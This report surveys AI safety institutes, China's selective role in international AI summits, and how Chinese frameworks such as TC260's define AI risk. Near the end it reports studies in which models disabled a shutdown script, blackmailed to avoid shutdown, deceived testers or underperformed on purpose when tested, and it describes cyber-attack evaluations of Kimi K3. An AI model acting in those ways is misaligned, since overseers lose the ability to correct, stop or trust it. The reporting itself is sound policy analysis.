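# China and international AI safety bodies: how Chinese institutions frame AI safety and why their participation has been selective

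## What AI safety institutes do and how their network formed

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and often tests AI models for them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through an international network of these bodies (the Network). China, home to several of the world's leading AI developers, is not a member. Chinese authorities handle AI safety at home through regulators and state-linked standards bodies. Abroad, they work through the United Nations and, since July 2026, through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement that month. Observers disagree about why China has joined some international AI safety efforts and stayed out of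 others, and part of their disagreement is about what the institutes are for and how their governments chose one another.

### The risks the institutes study

The institutes concentrate on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time and the systems developers build on them. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Washington think tank CSIS defines AI safety as a field of research into evaluating, preventing and mitigating the risks of advanced AI. CSIS takes this definition from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a British summit in November 2023, and interprets "advanced" to mean only systems at or beyond the current state of the art.

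A largely Chinese group of experts uses nearly the same definition in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). The paper defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work from Beijing and Cambridge for the World Internet Conference. Staff of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent contributed, but the text does not commit those companies. The definition is somewhat wider than the usual one because it includes the best models in specialised fields, as well as robots and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help).

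Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm that is hard to reverse. The standard example is a small group using an AI model to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh put catastrophic and existential risks in one category and think researchers still poorly understand what could trigger them. They consider crime, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing for now.

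Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could happen without anyone intending harm, for example if an AI agent copied itself onto machines its operators could not reach or hid its actions from them. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, raised the possibility in a statement to Parliament in February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he warned that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He added that the full extent of those risks was still unknown.

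### What an institute does

CSIS divides the work of AI safety institutes into research, testing and guidance. It argues that governments should do all three themselves because the technology moves too fast for officials to rely on outsiders, and because companies that test their own products have a financial interest in the result.

An institute needs the developer's agreement to test a model before its release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that let the US institute examine their models before and after release. The memoranda are not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The UK institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and in December 2024 it reported that it and the US institute had jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before release.

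By May 2026 the American body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) reports that figure and announces new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, because an ordinary model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester learns little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got around it.

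A joint British and American test from July 2026 gives a fair idea of what the work involves. The model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the testers wanted to know how well it could attack computer systems. They used two main exercises, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes in some detail:

- ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
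- "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

The result needs careful interpretation because the simulated network has no defenders and contains a deliberate way in. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their usual cyber tests. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models, so the comparison measures what the models can do and gives little indication of what a member of the public could get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The episode also shows that Chinese models are examined within the Network even though China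 is outside it. Kyle had told Parliament that the British institute would test models wherever they came from, open or closed.

AI safety institutes generally cannot forbid a model's release. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) explains that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would require developers to submit the most powerful models for review by the National Security Agency rather than CAISI's successor.

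The institutes' work advising other parts of government gets less attention. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems at the point of purchase. It also convenes a taskforce on AI and national security, made up of specialists from across the government. The British institute works with the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

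Institutes outside the UK and the US look different. The European Union's member is its AI Office, which has a regulatory role that includes developing codes of practice, as EU law requires, for the companies that make the most powerful models. France started with two existing institutions, a national measurement laboratory (LNE) and a computer science institute (Inria), which announced a joint evaluation programme in May 2024. Its present member is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Canada and India have also relied on coalitions of existing institutions. A country can therefore have an AISI without creating a new, self-contained agency. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is also a network of institutions.

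### How the Network formed

The Network grew out of agreements between pairs of governments. In April 2024 the United States signed a memorandum with Britain on cooperation between their institutes and opened a dialogue with the EU's AI Office on evaluation tools. Britain also had partnerships with Canada and France. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a wider grouping based on the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The signatories wanted a common scientific understanding of AI safety and methods that would work across borders. They did not settle how to achieve this, but members might coordinate research, share information, or exchange and jointly develop tests of models.

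The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their technical experts first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement but did not become members of the Network, while some countries joined before they had a safety institute. In September 2024, Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed that Kenya would take the last place. When CSIS surveyed the members that autumn, it treated Kenya, France and Australia as countries that had yet to set up their institutes. Membership therefore appears to have been a political choice in which the US government had a large say. CSIS also described the Network as an opportunity to extend American leadership in AI governance. This was a think tank's argument and not a statement of the members'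 aims, but readers in Beijing were very likely to notice it.

The Network has recently put much of its effort into making test results comparable. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they use different settings or mark its answers differently. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine learning conference, as they completed their first guidance on good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a test that fits the question, how to report settings and scoring, and how to elicit a model's best performance. Members have also published separately on harder problems. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods while withholding sensitive material, such as test data on biological or chemical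 weapons. Any scientific exchange between rival states would face the same difficulty of sharing methods without revealing sensitive material.

### The new names and the American mandate

The word "safety" has gone from the titles of the British institute, the American institute and the Network.

| Body | First name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
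| American institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
| The Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

In Britain the change was mostly one of emphasis. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) promised a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, announced a new team on criminal misuse, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change. He seems to have been right at least about loss of control, since a month later the institute set out its approach to technical solutions for both that and misuse.

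The American change was more substantial. When he announced it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the center towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples do not include loss of control, though the wording does not exclude it. The center must also assess "adversary" AI systems, look for backdoors and foreign influence in them, resist foreign regulation of American technology, and help secure American dominance of international standards.

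The newest name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical to Lutnick's, except that it uses the new term.

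The Network took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the British institute became its coordinator (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*). In July 2026 the Network still had the same ten members.

The British institute now has "security" in its name, and the American one deals mainly with national security, so it is harder to contrast Western bodies that work on safety with Chinese ones that work on security. In any case, the Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security".

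The American mandate probably matters more to China than any of the names. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking US-China strategic competition and protecting American AI from adversaries among CAISI's focus areas. A Chinese laboratory that joined the Network's work today would work alongside an agency instructed to search Chinese models for hidden flaws. That is a serious obstacle now, but it cannot explain why China was absent at the start, because the founding governments settled the membership months before Lutnick rewrote the mandate.

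The American institute has also lost some of its distance from politics. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cited two former officials who said the administration had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader, and its $10 million annual budget was about one-eighth of the British institute's. AP also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. By early December, NIST was again posting guidance under the center's new name, including a draft on how to measure the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

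Britain has the larger institute, but the leading models it most needs to test are American. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities judged them secure. Washington reversed the policy in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (2026). Narayan said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is.

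## Where China has signed, attended and stayed away

China has taken part in all four international AI summits held since 2023 and signed the main declaration at three of them: Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi. The exception was Seoul, in May 2024. This record is easy to misread because one summit can produce separate texts from heads of government, ministers and companies, often after separate meetings with different guest lists. The meaning of a missing Chinese signature therefore depends on whether Chinese officials attended the relevant meeting or were not invited.

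### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke for China at the opening session of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. He led a delegation of academics, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The list of confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

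The delegation used the summit to promote China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing had launched two weeks earlier. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, adds that the delegates asked for more representation of developing countries and an international mechanism open to every state.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States but not Russia, signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as did the European Union. The signatories accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentionally or not. They are particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they recognise that risks may come from both deliberate misuse and failures to control AI. China has therefore formally acknowledged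 the main risks that the safety institutes study.

The declaration commits its signatories to little. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could vary with national circumstances. They also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety. The present Network did not yet exist, and the declaration did not specify who would belong to such a group or what it would do.

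A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with ten AI companies. China is not on the list. The governments planned to develop common testing methods and, where it was safe, to share results with other countries where a model would be released. They also recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders tested frontier models before and after release, working with governments that had "aligned interests". The text is the British chair's account of the session, so nobody signed it.

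China's science ministry announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, The Japan Times (2023) reported, although China had at first appeared to take no part that day. Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants, Wu did not appear in the group photograph, and British officials declined to explain why. The two accounts could both be true if Wu attended a different session from the one on testing. The testing statement does not include China.

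### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Leaders met by video on 21 May and issued the Seoul Declaration, whose annex, the Statement of Intent, led to the Network. Ministers met in person the next day and adopted their own statement. Sixteen companies made a separate pledge. The Chinese government joined none of these texts, but the circumstances differed each time.

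The South Korean hosts did not invite China to the leaders' session. The Associated Press reported in *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (Michigan Public, 2024) that China did not plan to take part, which reads like a refusal. But according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, a South Korean presidential official was asked at a briefing the day before the summit why the hosts had not invited China. The official replied that those who attended the Bletchley summit had mainly settled the invitations among themselves. The official presumably meant the smaller meeting on the second day at Bletchley, since China had attended the summit itself.

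The ten countries and the European Union that endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) are exactly the governments on the Bletchley testing list, and the opening paragraph cites the Bletchley testing statement. The Network thus grew more directly out of the second-day group at Bletchley than out of the declaration that China signed.

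Commentators sometimes conflate the Seoul texts. Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, correctly note that Chinese representatives attended the summit but did not sign the text announcing an ambition to build an international network. That text came from the leaders' session, which Chinese officials did not attend, so the missing signature is poor evidence of what China would have done if asked.

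The ministerial statement is a better test, because China was present. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), an account by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the main participants in the ministers' sessions and the governments that adopted the statement. Of the 19 national governments it lists as participants, only China did not adopt the statement. In all, 27 countries and the European Union adopted it, including the United States, India, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Seoul statement, but neither is listed as a participant.

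The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and Tencent took part again. The published lists name only governments and organisations, so they do not show which official represented China.

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers went further than the Bletchley signatories had on several points:

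- They planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would count as severe if developers took no measures against them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.
- They described two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might give meaningful help to a non-state group trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission.
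- They accepted a growing role for governments in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models built in their own countries.
- They planned to share evaluation datasets, where appropriate, and to work together on guidelines for safety testing.

None of this is binding. The ministers "recognize", "plan" and have an "ambition", but they do not promise any specific test by a set date. Some of the wording that might look awkward for Beijing was not new, since China had already accepted references to human rights in the Bletchley text. The main additions were the thresholds and the practical cooperation on testing. A government could sign without having a safety institute, because the ministers allowed for cooperation through "other relevant institutions".

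In a note to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, British officials recorded that China had attended in person and engaged in the day's discussions on safety, and said they looked forward to further engagement. They did not explain why China had not signed, so it is unclear whether Chinese officials objected to a particular passage, lacked authority from Beijing to agree to the text, or had never meant to sign.

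The UK government announced that one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, had joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, alongside firms from the United States, the Middle East and elsewhere. According to MLex (2025), signatories promised to publish a safety framework, define when a severe risk would be intolerable, and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that level. The pledge is voluntary and commits the companies, not their governments.

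On 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, Britain added more names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, identified two of the additions as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI, and remarked on how quietly the organisers had made the change.

### San Francisco, November 2024

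The Network held its first meeting six months after Seoul, and the American hosts did not invite China to join the ten members. However, DigiChina reports that individual experts from Chinese institutions that work on safety joined some of the San Francisco meetings. Raimondo had hinted at this in September, when she said officials were still working out which scientists might come.

Some contact also took place outside the Network. Elmgren and Guest report that in October 2024 the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a newly founded local body, hosted the British AI safety institute for a meeting.

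China has still not joined the Network. Chinese specialists may still have attended later meetings or observed a joint test, since they could attend the San Francisco meeting without China being a member. In February 2025, DigiChina described China's involvement in the institutes' meetings and joint testing as uncertain.

### Paris, February 2025

China sent a far more senior representative to Paris than to Bletchley. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing led the delegation as Xi Jinping's special envoy, although Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, described the official delegation as rather low-key.

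China was among the 60 countries that adopted the Paris summit's declaration. The United States and Britain abstained, according to Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*. Nine months earlier, in Seoul, both countries had adopted a statement that China did not sign. The Paris declaration, by contrast, dealt mostly with wider access to AI and sustainable development, and omitted the risk thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to have ready by then. Many of the Chinese participants thought the summit had shifted from safety towards development and innovation, according to Geopolitechs. Some were shocked when the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, criticised European regulation, because they had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed about AI safety.

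Chinese institutions used the week to introduce CnAISDA. It appeared in an official list of side events as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", and according to its website, it was to represent China in dialogue with similar bodies abroad. Baidu and Lenovo also became founding members of a French-led alliance on the environmental effects of AI, which is separate from the safety pledge that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined.

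### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit produced the widest agreement. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks the total down into 86 countries and two organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91, which suggests that a few more joined afterwards. The lists name states, so they do not show who represented China.

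Governments that signed the New Delhi Declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI, a fair distribution of its benefits and respect for national sovereignty. They made no concrete commitments but highlighted several voluntary schemes, including one to pool research capacity across borders. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists Britain among the signatories this time, along with Russia, which had been missing from the lists at Bletchley and Seoul. Because so many governments signed and the declaration required so little of them, China's endorsement is weaker evidence of its position than its choices at Bletchley and Seoul.

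Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### Other forums and the overall record

At the United Nations, China supports the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member scientific panel. Two Chinese experts sit on the panel in a personal capacity, while the United States objects to the panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and has presented it as a complement to the UN's work, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. China and the United States held a first round of high-level talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes.

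At the summits, China has signed the broad declarations of principle, including one that mentioned catastrophic harm and problems of control. It has not joined any of the texts in which governments planned to coordinate the testing of frontier models. Only one of those texts, the Seoul ministerial statement, clearly came from a meeting China attended, so the summits provide only one case as evidence that China has turned down such cooperation when it had the chance.

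| Forum | Date | Type of commitment | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Governments' declaration of principles | Signed |
| Bletchley session on testing | November 2023 | Chair's statement on testing frontier models | Not among the listed participants |
| Seoul leaders' session | May 2024 | Leaders' declaration, with a statement of intent on a network of institutes | Not invited |
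| Seoul ministers' session | May 2024 | Ministerial statement on risk thresholds and testing | Attended, did not adopt |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024, enlarged February 2025 | Voluntary company pledge | Zhipu joined first, then MiniMax and 01.AI |
| Network meeting, San Francisco | November 2024 | Technical cooperation between members | Not a member; individual experts joined some meetings |
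| Paris summit | February 2025 | Governments' declaration of principles | Signed; the US and UK did not |
| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | Governments' declaration of principles | Signed |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | From 2026 | Scientific assessment and discussion | Supports both; two Chinese experts on the panel |
| WAICO | July 2026 | Agreement founding an intergovernmental body | Proposed it and hosts it |
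| US–China talks | May and November 2024 | Official dialogue; leaders' agreement on nuclear weapons | Took part and agreed |

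## What "AI safety" means in Chinese official documents

The word anquan (安全) covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies), so translators of Chinese AI documents have to choose between the two English words each time it appears. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has "safety" in the title, "security" in the principles and "safety and security" in one heading. TC260 is the national cybersecurity standards committee and works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter ChinAI, avoids the choice by writing "safety/security".

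The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes it hard for Chinese writers to distinguish the two in foreign names. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Safety Institute has become the AI Security Institute, but gives the new name in English, presumably because both names would be the same in Chinese.

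For the Communist Party, anquan also has a doctrinal meaning. In April 2014 Xi Jinping introduced a "holistic" concept of national security, which extends beyond defence and espionage to the economy, culture, technology and the environment. Its foundation is political security, which in practice means the security of party rule. In July 2024 the Third Plenum of the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. The call appears in the national security chapter of the plenum's decision, in a passage that also covers workplace accidents, food and medicines, biosecurity and cybersecurity. An official who follows that text has equally good reason to treat a faulty model as a public hazard and a politically unwelcome answer as a threat to the state.

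### Development and security

Chinese officials rarely mention AI security without also mentioning development, and their standard formula gives the two equal weight. TC260's first framework uses this formula, as does the latest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the same sentence, however, the 2026 edition makes innovation the top priority and calls risk prevention both the starting point and the goal. It gives no rule for cases where these aims conflict.

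Xi applied the formula to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. He said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks that China had never faced. He called for better laws, policies and ethical rules, and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would remain "safe, reliable and controllable". But most of the session was about self-reliance in chips and software and the wider use of AI in the economy.

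One of the principles in the 2026 framework repeats his wording about monitoring, warning and emergency response. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, used much of the rest on 15 September 2026, when reporters asked him about warnings from American AI researchers, one of whom had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026), Guo said that Beijing put equal emphasis on development and security, and he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". He treated the American warnings as a reason for all countries to govern AI together, with the United Nations in the main role.

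The formula is a poor guide to what officials will do, since they can cite it whether they loosen rules or tighten them. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gives the most workable interpretation in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He thinks regulators should set the strictness of each measure by the risk they find as a technology develops, rather than look for a fixed balance. The 2026 framework contains one such measure, a regulatory "sandbox" in which companies can test new products under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes.

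Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judge in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk in both what it says and what it does. The order of priorities in TC260's own text supports their view.

### Three editions of the Framework

The Framework, a series of documents from TC260, is the fullest official account of what counts as an AI risk in China. The committee has issued three editions, one each September during the CAC's national cybersecurity week. None is binding, though Wen expects regulators to use the latest as a benchmark.

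| Edition | Classes of risk | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Inherent; application | First official list of risks, each matched with countermeasures |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | Inherent; application; derivative | Five risk levels, open-weight models, jobs, more on weapons and loss of control |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | The same three | AI agents, robots, self-improving systems, reported cases of models resisting shutdown |

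Version 3.0 explains the three classes of risk by describing AI in three ways. As a product of information technology, AI has inherent risks, which are flaws such as false outputs, biased or poisoned training data, and weaknesses in chips and software. As a tool, it has application risks, because people can misuse it by mistake or on purpose. And because AI imitates and extends human intelligence, it can change society, the environment, culture and ethics, or even escape human control. The document calls these derivative risks, though the official English text also uses "secondary".

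Version 1.0 had only the first two classes. It listed disruption of the social order among the "ethical" risks of using AI. The last item on the whole list, also classed as an ethical risk, was a warning that future systems might copy themselves, become self-aware and try to seize control from people.

Version 2.0 added the third class of risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives job losses, energy demand and threats to education as examples. The committee also reorganised its advice by stage of an AI system's life, from development to daily use, instead of addressing developers, service providers and users separately as the first edition had. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes this as a move away from a static list of risks.

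Sheehan and Singer point to two other changes in 2.0. The first concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Chinese companies release many of them with government support, and Sheehan and Singer regard 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their dangers. TC260 warned that flaws in such a model would spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious versions. It proposed little in response, saying that developers should assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly. The second change was a fuller treatment of catastrophic risk. The drafters acknowledged that terrorists might get knowledge about weapons from AI systems, and they proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

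Version 3.0 also criticises closed models. It argues that because the company that makes a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, outsiders can hardly audit the rules and users cannot adjust them. The criticism is fair, but it is also convenient for China, whose best-known models are open-weight and whose main competitors sell closed ones.

The larger change in 3.0 is its attention to AI agents and robots. For agents, the committee lists stolen credentials, excessive permissions, misread instructions, tampered tools and corrupted memory. For robots, it adds spoofed sensors, physical injury, emotional dependence and failures that spread through a group of machines. Wen considers this a structural shift because an agent's actions in a computer network can now directly affect the physical world.

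The preface to 3.0 raises a more distant problem, which is whether the speed and direction of AI's self-improvement will outrun human foresight and control. It says AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, but concludes only that the matter needs attention and vigilance. A section on models is more specific, describing systems that break rules to finish a task, acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive testers or hide their abilities. A box beside it summarises reported cases, including models that disabled a shutdown script and kept working, and others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. In 2024 the same committee had treated such behaviour as a future concern.

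The committee does not name the studies behind these cases, but CAICT's January 2026 report names its sources for similar behaviour, and they are mostly foreign. Chinese specialists are evidently reading the same research as their counterparts in London and San Francisco. The report cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American non-profit, in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided being switched off in 7 of 100 trials despite an explicit instruction to allow it. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4, in a test scenario, resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs to avoid being shut down.

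### Grading two AI agents

Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Assessors consider where people use the system (the application scenario), how capable and independent it is (the level of intelligence), and how widely it operates (the scale). Version 3.0 keeps these criteria. A report by the state broadcaster CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), stresses that the new edition is meant to match the strictness of the measures to the level of risk.

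Two hypothetical agents show how the criteria work. A shop uses one to answer customers, and a grid company uses the other to decide, minute by minute, how much electricity each power station supplies.

| Criterion | Customer-service agent | Electricity-dispatch agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Retail; a mistake costs money or time | Critical infrastructure; a mistake can cut power to hospitals |
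| Level of intelligence | Looks up orders and passes refunds to an employee | Plans hours ahead and operates equipment without waiting for approval |
| Scale | Millions of customers, affected one at a time | A few operators, but everyone on the regional grid at once |
| Plausible level | Low or moderate | Major or extremely serious |

The levels in the last row are judgements, not the result of a formula. Sheehan and Singer found the grading system in 2.0 rather general, and its drafters wanted each sector's regulators to adapt it. The example shows why adaptation is necessary. If scale meant the number of users, the shop's agent would be rated the more dangerous of the two. It would make more sense for an energy regulator to count the people a single failure could harm.

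Changes in design would also change the grade. If the dispatch agent only made suggestions to a human engineer, an assessor could reasonably put it a level or two lower. If the shop let its agent issue refunds and read customers' full payment records, the grade should rise. An appendix to 3.0 on managing agents provides for such adjustments. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews, under the appendix each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve high-risk operations, and the operator should withdraw the agent's credentials when it goes out of service. The commentator compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

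The two agents could run on the same underlying model and still get different grades. The British and American institutes, by contrast, mostly test what a model can do before anyone knows all its uses. Grading by use works well for power grids, but it handles poorly the case that worries those institutes most, in which a single user of an ordinary chatbot gets help with a pathogen. "Level of intelligence" could cover that case, but only if regulators interpret it to include dangerous knowledge. The first edition had a provision closer to the institutes' approach. It proposed that the authorities register any AI system whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, as well as systems in specified industries.

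### Four risks on one list

The Framework puts dangers that would be familiar at any Western safety institute next to others that no such institute studies. Four of them show the range:

- **Loss of control.** In 1.0 this is the prospect of AI seizing power from people. In 3.0 it appears among the flaws of present-day models and among the derivative risks, and preventing it is one of the five governing principles.
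- **Biological misuse.** In 1.0, TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It tells developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data.
- **Ideological security.** The same edition lists this among the things that false or harmful AI-generated content can threaten, together with citizens' lives and property and national security. A separate entry covers "cognitive warfare", including interference in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. OhmyNews reports that both subjects remain in 3.0.
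- **Supply chains.** Clause 2.1.4(c) of 3.0 accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the global AI supply chain maliciously. It names chips, software, tools and services as the things at risk. Apart from services, the complaint was already there in 1.0.

In the last and strangest entry, TC260 classes foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI, alongside software bugs and faulty chips, even though another government's decision is not a technical flaw. The entry makes more sense under the party's broad concept of security, which covers development, because losing the supply of chips would threaten development. The committee does not object to export controls as such, since in 1.0 it told Chinese companies that provide models abroad to comply with export control requirements.

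According to OhmyNews, Americans fear that technology will escape human control, while Beijing fears that it will escape the order of state and society, and counts American technology controls among the causes. This description fits the entries that only China has, but it understates how much attention 3.0 gives to models that deceive testers or resist shutdown, which are failures of human control in the American sense.

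The British and American lists are much shorter and consist mainly of weapons, cyberattacks and, in Britain's case, crime and loss of control. Neither institute studies job losses, energy use or AI's effect on national ideology, and the British one does no work on bias, which TC260 includes. The American institute does have a political task, which is to look for foreign influence in rival countries' models.

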